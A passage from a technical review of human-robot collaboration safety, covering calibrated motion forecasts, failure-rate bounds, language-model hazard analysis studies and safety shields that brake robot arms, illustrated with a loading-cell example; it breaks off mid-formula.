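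Coverage can also fail if software calculates it in the wrong space. Ma, Li and Liang (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware calibrated 3D human motion forecasting*, converted poses into codes with an invertible network and calibrated the sets of codes. At a target of 0.95, the sets contained only 0.793 of the real poses on Human3.6M, about four times the intended miss rate, and Thumm and colleagues cite this result as a warning. In theory, an invertible network preserves coverage if the software converts the whole set of codes back exactly, but the converted set has a complicated shape, and any approximation of it can leave out real poses. Engineers should therefore always measure coverage in metres, in the physical space where the arm and the hand can collide.

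Even correct overall coverage does not guarantee coverage of a particular kind of movement. Suppose a one-second reach under the arm occurs in 0.1% of the 30-second loading cycles. These reaches take up about 1 second in 30,000, but a bound with 99.99% coverage may fail for 3 seconds in 30,000. The bound could therefore fail throughout every reach under the arm and still meet its coverage target.

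### When the next case is different

The ranking argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all wouldn't change how probable the data are. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition, but a change of worker or task usually breaks it. If a second worker moves faster, 5% of that worker's hand positions might fall outside the 0.18 m sphere instead of 1%. The calculation would still give 0.18 m, with no sign of the error. Moving a bin or switching to heavier parts could have the same effect.

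Consecutive video frames are also a problem because each is almost a copy of the one before. At 25 frames a second, 9,999 frames satisfy the formula's minimum but take less than seven minutes to record and show one person making a few movements. Wei and colleagues count a whole movement as one case, so the frames within it can depend on each other in any way. This makes the assumption more believable but leaves far fewer cases.

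Most published tests are set up so that exchangeability is easy to satisfy. Wei and colleagues calibrated and tested on the same Human3.6M actor. Hossain and colleagues shuffled forecasting windows from one pool, used 512 for calibration and tested on another 1,024. They acknowledge that the guarantee becomes only an empirical calibration if conditions change. In *CUPS*, Zhang and Carlone (2025) describe data on human pose and body shape as "not fully exchangeable" and derive two bounds on how much this could reduce coverage.

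Thumm and colleagues made the test harder by calibrating on one actor and testing on another. The miss rate was 1.6 in 10,000, against a target of 1 in 10,000. The excess is small, but it was measured on a single pair of actors doing the same activities.

The robot's own behaviour can also break exchangeability. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian who crosses differently in front of a fast car than in front of a slow one. A bound calibrated on the slow car allows the car to speed up, which changes the pedestrian's behaviour and invalidates the bound.

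They get around this by changing the robot's plan in small steps. At each step, the software recalibrates on new observations and adds a margin for how much the next plan could change people's behaviour. Suppose a worker's path shifts by at most 0.3 m for each 1 m/s change in the robot arm's speed. Raising the speed from 0.5 to 0.6 m/s would then add 0.03 m to the radius. The method depends on knowing this limit, and a startled worker may react far more strongly than any earlier trial suggested. For 99% confidence, the formula also requires more than 921 recorded trajectories per step for an error rate of 5%, and more than 230 million for 1 in 10,000.

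Generative models can also help when conditions change. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model to generate movements for a given condition, such as a certain traffic density. During operation, the software observes the current condition, generates calibration data for it and adds a margin for errors in that data. An engineer could use the same method for the condition "part on the floor" in the loading cell. The margin covers differences between generated and real movements only up to a chosen size, so someone still has to compare the two. Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in a simulator, not with real people.

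### Correcting the bound during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, does without exchangeability. After each forecast, the software checks whether the person stayed inside the set and adjusts the working error rate:

ε_new = ε_old + γ(ε − miss)

Here ε is the target error rate, γ is the step size, and miss is 1 if the person left the set and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the working error rate, which makes the next set larger. If the person stays in the set, the rate rises slightly and the next set is smaller.

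Over a long period, the share of misses approaches the target even if the worker or the task changes. However, Rahaman and colleagues point out that an average over time doesn't ensure safety at each moment, as do Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues. In the loading cell, the sets could contain the hand on every reach to the tray and miss it on every reach under the arm, while the overall share of misses still met the target.

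The method also relies on misses to find the right size for its sets. With a target of 1 in 10,000, one miss enlarges the sets as much as 9,999 successes shrink them. At 25 forecasts a second, the sets would return to their earlier size after about seven minutes without another miss. That is reasonable for forecasting electricity demand, where a miss costs money, but beside a robot arm, the miss that enlarges the sets may also injure someone.

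### From camera images to spheres

Thumm and colleagues built the most complete system of this kind, from the camera to the robot. It works as follows:

1. A vision network, YOLO26, finds 13 joints in the images from two cameras. The researchers adapted it to return a covariance for each joint as well as a position.
2. The software combines the two views into joint positions in three dimensions and carries the covariances along. An occluded elbow therefore enters the forecast with a larger uncertainty than a visible one.
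3. A transformer takes the last 50 poses, or 2 seconds, and predicts the next 10, or 0.4 seconds, with a covariance for each joint.
4. Calibrated thresholds turn the result into 130 spheres, one for each joint at each future time step. Each sphere has a target coverage of 99.99%.
5. For moments between two time steps, the software enlarges the earlier sphere at 2.0 m/s. It then joins neighbouring spheres into capsules that enclose the limbs.

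A safety shield compares these capsules with the robot's planned motion and allows the motion only if the robot could stop before the two overlap.

Two monitors check for out-of-distribution inputs, which differ from the data used for training or calibration. One checks the camera image and the other the sequence of poses. Both use gradients, which show how the network's output responds to small changes in its weights. An input gets a high score if the output depends strongly on weights that the training data barely constrained. This works similarly to κ but applies to the whole network.

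False alarms are a serious problem for such monitors. If 5% of images were flagged independently and every forecast needed 50 good images in a row, 92.3% of forecasts would be unavailable. The software therefore fills the gaps with its own earlier forecasts. This reduced interruptions by 24%, but the software still accepted a new forecast only about 75% of the time. The coverage guarantee doesn't extend to the reused forecasts, because the researchers didn't calibrate on them.

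In tests, the image monitor distinguished Human3.6M images from pictures of tigers almost perfectly, and the motion monitor did nearly as well at detecting poses in shuffled order, but these are easy cases. On the test recordings, filtering out flagged inputs removed only 2 of the 436 forecasts in which a joint left its sphere. Nearly all the failures came from inputs that the monitors did not flag, so a monitor for unusual inputs can't replace a correct bound.

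The median computing time was 65.86 ms on a high-end graphics card, of which the two monitors took about 45 ms. A camera delivers a new image every 40 ms, so the software can't finish processing one image before the next arrives. In the loading cell, a delay of 66 ms would add 0.17 m to the separation distance. The median doesn't show how long the slowest forecast could take, and Thumm and colleagues leave real-time guarantees to future work.

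They compared their spheres with a model based on ISO 13855, which starts from the last measured pose and lets every joint move at up to 2.0 m/s in any direction. They also tried a single threshold for the whole forecast and spheres sized by the Gaussian formula without calibration.

| Method | Median volume | Misses per joint and time step | Simulated contacts | Upper bound on PFH_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
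| ISO 13855 model | 0.686 m³ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Calibrated spheres | 0.090 m³ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Single calibrated threshold | 0.413 m³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gaussian spheres, uncalibrated | 0.011 m³ | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 24,722 | 1.6 × 10⁻² |

The calibrated spheres have 7.6 times less volume than those of the ISO 13855 model. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, their radius is about half as large, roughly 0.28 m instead of 0.55 m. The radius is the more useful comparison when a robot arm has to pass a person.

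For 99.99% coverage, the Gaussian formula sets each sphere's radius at about 4.6 standard deviations, but the person left the spheres 68 times as often as intended because large errors were far more common than a Gaussian distribution predicts. Calibration roughly doubled the typical radius and lowered the bound on dangerous failures by a factor of about 17,000.

The single threshold was safer still, and its spheres had a smaller median volume than those of the ISO 13855 model. But the largest 5% of its spheres exceeded 6.35 m³, compared with 3.24 m³ for ISO 13855. A robot using the single threshold would sometimes have to stop for a person it could pass under ISO 13855.

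### From missed forecasts to dangerous failures

Even with 99.99% coverage, the shield could miss often, because it checks the robot's motion every 4 ms, or 900,000 times an hour. If each check had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a miss, the shield would average 90 misses an hour. These would come in bursts, because about ten checks in a row rely on the same camera image. Few would lead to contact, since the arm would also have to be moving through the place where the hand or elbow had gone.

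The 99.99% also applies to each of the 130 spheres separately, so the chance that at least one of them fails is much higher. Thumm and colleagues put it at no more than 1.30%, which would allow up to 11,700 failed checks an hour. To get from there to a rate of dangerous failures, they multiply three factors:

PFH_D ≤ (checks per hour) × P(F) × P(D | F)

F is a forecast in which at least one joint leaves its sphere. D is a dangerous failure, in which the robot touches the person during a motion the shield had approved.

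| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per hour | 900,000 | One check every 4 ms |
| P(F) | At most 1.30 × 10⁻² | 436 failed forecasts for one actor |
| P(D given F) | At most 8.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4 contacts in 265 billion random placements |
| PFH_D | At most 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Product of the three |

For the second factor, the researchers accounted for overlapping recordings, which contain less information than independent ones. For the third, they replayed the failed forecasts at random positions and orientations within 10 m of a simulated arm carrying out a recorded pick-and-place task. With these placements, the person was in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes per hour.

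The result is just under the PL d limit of 10⁻⁶, with a stated confidence of 99.999%. It is this close to the limit partly because the calculation uses an upper limit on the contact probability. Four contacts in 265 billion placements give an estimated probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, but the upper limit at this confidence level is more than five times as high. Using the observed frequency instead would give a PFH_D of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

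The result is much more sensitive to the 2.3 minutes. If contacts rise in proportion to the time a person spends in the robot's path, 2.5 minutes per hour would put the bound over the limit. A worker in the loading cell might be in the arm's path for half of every hour. The bound would then be about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ and the figure based on the observed frequency would be 2.3 × 10⁻⁶, both over the limit.

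Random placement also removes the connection between what people do and where they do it. In the loading cell, the worker crouches because a part has fallen under the arm, so the hardest movement to forecast happens in the most dangerous place. In the simulation, a failed forecast was equally likely at any distance from the arm that the random placement allowed.

The 265 billion placements reuse the same 436 failures, each about 600 million times. They give a very precise estimate of how often those failures would lead to contact, but the estimate doesn't cover movements the actor never made, such as a stumble or a sudden grab. The researchers also left out test data in which any body part moved faster than 2.0 m/s, because the ISO 13855 model assumes this never happens. The estimate therefore excludes the quickest reaches.

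The system assumes exactly one person is in view, so its guarantee doesn't cover a colleague who walks up to help. Thumm and colleagues also ran it with a real arm and a depth camera. The robot stopped before the operator could reach it in every trial, though they don't report the number of trials.

They describe the PFH_D result as necessary but not sufficient for PL d, partly because the system has only one hardware channel. The figure of 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ covers wrong forecasts but not equipment failures. If the camera froze while the worker was standing still, the software could keep receiving normal-looking poses after the worker had reached under the robot's arm.

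## Hazard analysis with language and vision-language models

Motion forecasts cannot reveal hazards like a frozen camera, so someone has to think of them. Researchers use language models to write test scenarios and turn accident reports into pictures, and are now trying them on hazard analysis. Before a robot cell opens, a model can list what might go wrong. Once the cell is running, the model can check instructions or watch the scene for danger.

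### Guide words and unsafe control actions

Hazard analysts usually follow a structured method. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the 1960s, a team applies guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to each intended function of a system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies a version for computer systems, with the guide words "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value", to a two-armed robot that holds up patients with little upper-body strength during a breast X-ray. "Early" might mean that the robot moves before the patient is ready, and "value" might mean that it pushes too hard.

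Stefanakos and colleagues also used systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which describes a system as controllers that give commands and receive feedback. Analysts look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that are missing, harmful in the circumstances, badly timed, or applied for too short or too long a time. They then ask what could cause each one and write a constraint to prevent it. Many of the hazards that Stefanakos and colleagues found involved no broken part and came from bad timing or from people misreading what the robot was doing.

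The protective stop is one control action in the loading cell. The safety controller commands the arm to stop, then holds it still until the worker is clear.

| Type | Unsafe case | Possible cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | The arm keeps moving while the worker reaches under it | The bench hides the worker, or the camera has frozen | Cover the space under the arm with a second sensor, and stop if an image repeats |
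| Harmful | The arm stops while pressing the worker's hand against the bench, and holds it there | The brakes lock the joints wherever the arm is | Let a person push the stopped arm away |
| Late | The stop starts 0.1 s late, which costs 0.26 m of separation | An overloaded computer delays an image | Stop if an image is overdue |
| Too short | The arm restarts while the worker is still under it | The scanner loses sight of the worker, so the controller treats the cell as empty | Require someone who can see the whole cell to confirm the restart |

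The arm can restart above a crouching worker even when the scanner and the controller both work as designed. STPA leads the analyst to ask when a missing stop would be dangerous, but no guide word mentions a dropped part, so the analyst has to know the job. Stefanakos and colleagues got this knowledge from radiographers, roboticists and a charity for people with spinal injuries, whereas a language model has to get it from text.

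### What the models' lists contain

*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) reports an early test in which ChatGPT answered 78 STPA questions about three versions of a water heater. A typical question was whether switching on the heater too early could make the water dangerously hot. About 64% of the answers contained something useful. By word count, 35% of the text was correct and useful, 38% was correct but not useful, and the rest was wrong. The wrong share rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complicated.

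Those figures are out of date, since the model was a version of GPT-3. The design of the test still matters, because Diemert and Weber wrote every question, so ChatGPT had to judge suggested hazards without having to identify any itself.

Later studies asked models to write the unsafe control actions. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), human raters judged 50 of them for a braking controller and found 39 correct and useful, 6 correct but useless, and 5 wrong. The example comes from a published STPA handbook, so the model may have seen a worked answer in training. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites two studies with worse results. In a study by Charalampidou and others, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote. In a study by Qi and others, only 19–37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four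 models were valid.

These percentages describe only what is on the list. If 39 of 50 items are good, the analyst knows that 22% of the list is wasted effort, but not whether the system has 40 important hazards or 80. To count the missing ones, the analyst needs a second list that doesn't come from the model.

For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 analyses by certified engineers to use as reference answers, though these concern cars rather than robots. All the analyses cover one type of fault, in which a car produces drive force that nobody requested. Each describes a situation, with details such as the speed, the weather and the other road users, and explains how the fault could hurt someone. The engineers also rated severity, exposure and controllability (how easily the people involved could avoid harm). A lookup table turns the three ratings into a safety level.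 The lowest level, QM, requires no special safety measures. ISO 13849-1 uses three similar judgements to set the performance level that a robot's safety function needs.

Nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, received three solved examples with each task. Every model scored at least 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.20 for explaining how the fault leads to a dangerous event in the given situation. Explanations often scored low because they left out an important detail. Wu and colleagues describe the models as good at hazard analysis and weak at rating risk, but the high average for hazard analysis depends heavily on the easy task of naming the people at risk.

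The ratings were worse, with the best model scoring 0.261 for the safety level on a scale that gives rare and common levels equal weight. When Wu and colleagues asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the share of higher-level cases wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. For the most serious level in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. Yet most of the models became more accurate overall, and one went from 24% to 53%, probably because QM is a common answer in the data and models that give it more often are right more often. An engineer who chose the prompt with the higher accuracy could therefore end up underrating many more serious hazards.

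### From object properties to safety requirements

Models also list the same hazard more than once in different words. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked a model to reason step by step about a household robot delivering hot water. It produced six variations on the risk of slipping, the kind of output their reviewers called "Correct Nonsense".

ARGOS tries to get the language model to describe more specific hazards by giving it physical properties to combine. Suppose the instruction is to deliver hot soup while a child is playing. Software picks out "child" and "delivery" and looks them up in a rule base written by experts, which links a child with sudden sideways movement and a delivery with the need to keep the load steady. The model then has to describe a hazard that arises from the combination. Here, the robot brakes hard to avoid the child, and the soup spills and scalds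 the child.

In a second stage, the software retrieves relevant clauses from ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, and adds the robot's limits, such as its maximum deceleration. The model turns this information into a safety requirement. For the soup, the requirement was to limit deceleration whenever the robot carries something hot.

An engineer still has to work out the side effects of such a requirement. If the arm in the loading cell carried an open container of hot liquid and braked half as hard, its stopping time would double to 0.6 s and the protective separation distance would grow from 1.09 m to 1.72 m. Gentler braking prevents the scald but makes a collision more likely unless the arm also slows down or keeps further away.

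Chen and colleagues generated 365 hazard scenarios from 48 starting situations. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems rated a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. A language model also rated them. The table shows the scores out of 10 for finding rare or hidden risks.

| Method | Language-model judge | Human reviewers |
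|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.24 | 6.43 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.66 | 5.29 |
| ARGOS | 8.56 | 7.26 |

ARGOS ranked first with both the model judge and the human raters. Step-by-step reasoning was rated higher than the plain prompt by the judge, but people marked it down for repetition. A developer relying on the judge to choose between those two would therefore have picked the more repetitive one. In a separate test that used only a model judge, retrieving clauses from the standard without the physical properties did not improve results overall.

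The rule base is also the weak point, because people have to write each rule. An expert wrote the one that links a child with sudden movement. For the loading cell, someone would have to add that small parts roll and that workers pick them up.

### Questioning a plan's assumptions

Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, used a language model to improve the description of the world from which a robot plans. This description lists possible situations and actions, along with each action's requirements and intended effects. A simple scripted chatbot plays the red team. It lists the transitions the description allows, then lists the assumptions behind each action, and then asks broader questions, such as whether independent records of failures exist. ChatGPT answers with suggested changes, and a person narrows them to between two and five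 at each level.

Listing assumptions mechanically can reveal hazards that nobody thought of while brainstorming. For example, if the loading cell's description included "lower the arm to the bench", the chatbot would ask whether the space below is always empty. But it can only question what is already in the description, so new situations have to come from ChatGPT or the person.

After five rounds in each of eight settings, from house cleaning to a lunar habitat, the researchers created 400 planning tasks containing failures taken from outside documents. A standard planner solved 350 of them (87.5%). Because the failures came from outside documents, this is a better check for missing hazards than rating the model's own suggestions. But the person working with ChatGPT was one of the researchers, and the study did not include a comparison with people working without it.

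They also ran 12 trials on two real robots, which handled the hazard safely in 10. In the other two, the lighting changed how colours appeared and the vision software missed the hazard.

### Checking an instruction before the robot moves

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language and use a language model to turn them into plans. Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, built SafeGate to stop dangerous instructions before that happens. It has six stages:

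1. A language model analyses the instruction at three levels (the task, the surroundings and the person being served) for four kinds of hazard: physical, psychological, operational and consequential. It lists the hazards it finds and any missing information.
2. Software matches each hazard to a template written by people, which states how to prevent it.
3. Fixed rules decide what happens next. SafeGate rejects the instruction if a severe hazard can't be prevented. It defers to a person if a hazard has no template or if critical information is missing. Otherwise, it authorises the task.
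4. For authorised tasks, software combines the templates into a contract. This contains conditions that must always hold, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that trigger a halt.
5. A planner proposes a sequence of actions, and a checker tests every step against the contract.
6. While the robot works, a monitor checks the contract before and after each action.

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 instructions. They compared SafeGate with two language models working alone and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that check robots against safety constraints.

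| System | Safe instructions authorised | Unsafe instructions authorised | Ambiguous instructions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot defer |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot defer |

SafeGate was much less disruptive than the plain models, and it authorised none of the 100 unsafe instructions, though with 100 tests the true rate could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. It did worst on ambiguous instructions, where the right response is to ask for clarification. It deferred on fewer than a third of them, while GPT-4o on its own deferred on more than nine in ten. In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated tasks, but all 30 were hazardous, so a system that blocked everything would have scored the same.

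The fixed rules make the decision predictable, but they apply only to what the language model listed in stage 1. If the model lists no hazards and no missing information, the rules authorise the task. Suppose someone tells the arm in the loading cell to fetch the next part, and the scene description doesn't mention the part on the floor. The model would then be unlikely to list a worker crouching under the arm as a hazard, so the contract would probably omit it.

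The timing of the checks creates another gap. If one movement of the arm takes two seconds, a hand can enter its path and be crushed before the monitor's next check. SafeGate can filter instructions, but the cell therefore still needs a protective stop that works continuously.

### Recognising danger in text, pictures and video

Vision-language models could watch the scene directly. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov et al., 2025) tests this ability with a benchmark called ASIMOV-2.0. Two of its three parts are based on emergency-room records of real injuries. One has 319 written scenarios. For each, the model has to choose the most likely injury, rate its severity and predict how a proposed action would change the risk. The other has 287 generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds, about a third of which show a realistic injury. The model has to recognise the risk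 and identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury.

The third part tests whether a model's answers stay within a robot's limits. The model receives a generated picture and a rule, such as a maximum weight, and has to point to objects that the robot may handle. People supplied or checked the correct answers in all three parts.

The largest models of September 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1) picked the right injury in 92.3% of written scenarios on average. The best score for predicting the effect of an action, which a robot needs to do when choosing actions, was only 74%. Accuracy at recognising risks was lower on video than on text, by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In the picture test, models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are a baseline for comparison but weak evidence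 of what current models can do.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last safe moment was off by 0.75 s on average, and in 56% of videos it was within half a second. In the loading cell, stopping 0.75 s late would reduce the separation by 1.95 m, more than the whole protective distance. The task is also easier than live monitoring, because the model is asked about a finished clip, while a robot has to act before it knows how the scene ends. The model's computing time adds to the delay. Smaller models respond faster but generally scored lower, which is a problem for a robot that has to run its model on board.

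Danger can also come from a combination of readings that look harmless individually. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, Iqbal (2026) gave sensor data to five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They were nearly perfect at detecting when one sensor exceeded its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several sensors were high and each stayed below its limit. The equivalent in the loading cell would be an arm moving slightly fast while a worker is slightly close and looking away.

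### Scoring danger with a formula

A formula can combine such readings without a language model. Katranis and colleagues calculate three indicators from 0 to 1 for every moment and add them up:

R = (r_D + r_V + 2r_H) / 4

The distance indicator r_D is 1 when the person is at or inside a minimum distance and falls exponentially beyond it. The speed indicator r_V depends on how fast the arm moves and whether it is moving toward the person. The head indicator is r_H = 1 − e^(−(θ/c)²), where θ is the horizontal angle between the direction the person faces and the direction to the robot's gripper, and c sets how quickly the indicator rises. The head indicator has double weight because it is the only one based on human attention.

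In a recorded handover, Katranis and colleagues compared an attentive person with a distracted one. The robot moved the same way both times, so the speed indicator hardly differed, while the head indicator stayed near 0 for the attentive person and near 1 for the distracted one.

The weights can give a higher total to a worker who is in less danger. Suppose the worker in the loading cell bends down for a dropped part directly below the gripper while the arm approaches at full speed. The distance and speed indicators are both 1. The worker is looking at the floor, but their head points towards the gripper horizontally, so r_H is about 0 and the total is 0.50. A second worker stands near the edge of the arm's reach and looks away while the arm moves away from them at full speed. With r_D = 0.1, r_V = 0.75 and r_H = 1, the total is 0.71.

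An engineer can find this mistake with simple arithmetic and fix it by including the vertical head angle or using the largest indicator instead of the average. Katranis and colleagues also advise looking at each indicator as well as the total. Finding a similar mistake in a language model takes many test cases.

In *GPTAlly*, Bastin, Hasegawa and colleagues combine a rule-based danger score with GPT-4's judgment. GPT-4 chooses a factor between 0 and 2 based on what the user says, and part of the score is multiplied by it. If the user says "I am very confident around robots", the score falls and the arm can move faster. GPT-4's factors followed a similar trend to those chosen by 32 people. But this agreement doesn't make the factor safe, because confidence doesn't protect a worker from injury in a collision. It would be safer to let the model raise the danger score but never lower it.

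Testing any of these monitors requires recordings of things going wrong. *LiHRA* (Plahl, Katranis and colleagues, 2025) provides recordings of a handover, a polishing task and a person standing near a moving robot arm, each performed both safely and with a staged collision. It combines laser scans with the robot's joint data and the tracked positions of the person's head, shoulders and hands.

They estimated the force of each contact by subtracting the joint torques predicted by a model of the arm from the measured torques. The collision during the handover produced a clear peak. The other two were harder to see because the arm gave way and stopped before the force became high. The recordings also contain intended contact, so a monitor has to distinguish a hand taking a box from a hand being hit.

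LiHRA has 4,431 scans, about seven minutes of recording, with three accidental collisions acted out by someone who knew they were coming. This is enough to check that a monitor works at all, but a monitor that caught all three could still miss up to 63% of such collisions (the upper bound at 95% confidence).

### When a list stops people from looking

A model's fluent list of hazards can look complete and still omit the most important one. Siddique argues that seeing such a list can also make analysts worse at finding what is missing. They may think in the model's categories, check its items instead of looking for others, and doubt a hazard they thought of if the model didn't list it. Their managers may also give them less time after seeing a draft appear in minutes.

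Suppose an analyst working alone would find 70% of the hazards in a cell and a model would find 60%. If they work separately and their misses are unrelated, together they find 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 88%. If the analyst instead starts from the model's list, checking it leaves less effort for searching. Siddique estimates, without measuring it, that reviewers spend 60–70% of their effort on verification. If 35% of the effort goes into searching and the success of the search shrinks in proportion, the analyst finds 0.35 × 0.7, or about 25%, of what the model missed. Together they then find 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.245, or just under 70%, which is no better than the analyst working alone. The real loss may be smaller, since the first hours of a search usually find the most, but doubt and shorter deadlines would increase it.

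The evidence that this happens comes mostly from other fields. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on a task beyond the AI's abilities. Diemert and Weber, however, found that reading ChatGPT's reasoning, even when it was wrong, often led them to ideas that were not in its answer. But they were two experts examining every word for a study, and they read more closely than a busy integrator would read a list.

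A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could ask several teams of analysts to assess the loading cell, give half of them a model's hazard list that leaves out the dropped part, and count how many teams in each group identified that hazard. None of the hazard-analysis studies described here ran such a test.

Most researchers answer the objection by saying that the model should broaden a human analysis, not replace it. Chen and colleagues describe ARGOS as an assistant for experts, and Wu and colleagues recommend current models for exploring hazards and for documentation. Whether a model broadens the analysis depends on the order of work. Siddique recommends choosing that order deliberately, for example by having people finish their own list before asking the model what is missing, or by having people and the model work separately and merging the results.

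Comparing hazard lists made separately by analysts and a model also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both missed. If the analysts find 20 hazards, the model finds 15, and 12 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The combined list has 23, so about two are still missing. This assumes that the analysts and the model miss hazards independently. In practice, both are likely to miss an obscure hazard, so the number still missing is probably higher.

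The software around the model needs its own hazard analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and finds hazards that an analysis of the robot would not include. For example, someone could tamper with the system description, a report could go out with unresolved errors, or results from different model versions could be mixed with no record of which version produced each result. If a supplier updated the model between two reviews of the loading cell, the reach under the arm could disappear from the list of hazards even though the cell had not changed.

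## Turning a forecast into a slower or stopped robot

A forecast protects people only if a controller slows or stops the arm in response. Most designs use two layers. A learned model, which may be large, slow and sometimes wrong, proposes a motion, and a small controller, simple enough for engineers to verify, allows or blocks it. *SHARP* (2021) defines this second layer, the shield, as a set of safe states plus a control rule that keeps the robot inside that set whatever the person does.

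The two layers can run at different rates. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) gives the example of a learned agent that picks a new target 5 times a second, under a shield that checks the motion 250 times a second. A hand moving at 1.6 m/s can travel 0.32 m between two of the agent's decisions, but only about 6 mm between two checks.

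### One cycle of a safety shield

Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, describe SARA shield, which repeats the following steps every few milliseconds:

1. Take the next small step of the motion that the planner or policy wants.
2. Append a stopping path, which brakes the arm to a standstill along the route it was already following.
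3. Compute the space that each link of the arm could occupy until it stands still, allowing for small tracking errors. Compute the space that each part of the person's body could reach in the same time, starting from its last measured position and moving at top speed in any direction.
4. Check, for one short time interval after another, whether any of these spaces overlap.
5. If none do, carry out the step and store its stopping path. Otherwise, follow the stopping path stored in the previous cycle.

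Suppose the worker in the loading cell starts bending down for a dropped part. The check still passes for a few cycles. Then the space the hand could reach overlaps the space the arm needs to take its next step and then stop, so the check fails and the arm starts braking along the stored path. The shield keeps checking new steps as the arm slows. If the worker straightens up, a check may pass again, and the arm speeds up without having come to a full stop.

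The interval-by-interval comparison lets the arm pass through a place that the worker's hand could reach only later. It also accounts for direction, so an arm moving away from the worker needs less room than one approaching. Shields of this kind can let a robot keep moving when a person is about 0.2 m away.

Braking along the planned route also suits learned policies, because pushing the arm sideways to avoid a person can put it in positions absent from the policy's training data. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025) applied path-consistent braking to diffusion policies and achieved up to 68% better task success than reactive methods.

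### Why the guarantee lasts

The shield checks less than half a second of motion, but its guarantee has no time limit because the arm never moves without a verified way to stop. This follows by induction. The arm starts at a standstill, which counts as safe. In each later cycle, it already has a verified stopping path, and it either takes a new step that comes with another verified stopping path or follows the old one to a standstill.

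This holds only if the sensors measure the person's pose with a known maximum error and delay, the arm follows its commanded path within a known error, and the person stays below the assumed top speed. A frozen camera violates the first condition, and worn brakes may violate the second. The assumed speed is 1.6 m/s in the 2024 version of the shield and 2.0 m/s in the 2022 version, although the papers for both cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855.

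The simplest form of SARA shield forbids any contact with a moving arm. The shield can also use power and force limiting, with energy limits that depend on the body part, the shape of the tool and the type of contact. For a sharp edge touching a hand, the limit is 0.375 J if the hand can move away and 0.02 J if the arm could clamp it. For the robot in one of the experiments, which had an effective mass of 4.26 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of 0.42 m/s and 0.10 m/s.

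To tell the two cases apart, the shield checks whether the person could be touching a fixed surface, whether the gap between arm and surface is narrow enough to trap the body part, and whether any point of the arm is moving towards the surface. It makes a similar check for hands caught between two links of the arm. This mode relies on the further assumption that people don't actively move into painful contact, though a worker snatching at a falling part might.

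The researchers recorded six people doing five tasks each while the robot stood still, then simulated how much of its planned motion the robot would have completed beside them.

| Safety method | Planned motion completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone comes within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Shield that forbids contact | 59.2% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamping | 82.3% |
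| SARA shield | 92.6% |

With a real arm, SARA shield completed 93.7%, while the shield that forbids contact completed 55.9%. None of these methods forecasts what the person will do. Even with worst-case assumptions about human movement, good measurements of the person's pose and the arm's stopping path were enough to raise the completion rate from 6.8% to 59.2%. A learned forecaster should therefore have to outperform a shield rather than a fixed zone.

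### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function does a similar job with a single inequality. It gives every state a number h, and in the convention used here the state is safe while h ≤ 0. (Many texts reverse the sign.) For a minimum gap d_min between hand and arm, h = d_min − d, where d is the current gap. The controller picks the command u closest to the planner's command u_nom, by minimising ½‖u − u_nom‖², subject to

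dh/dt ≤ −α(h)

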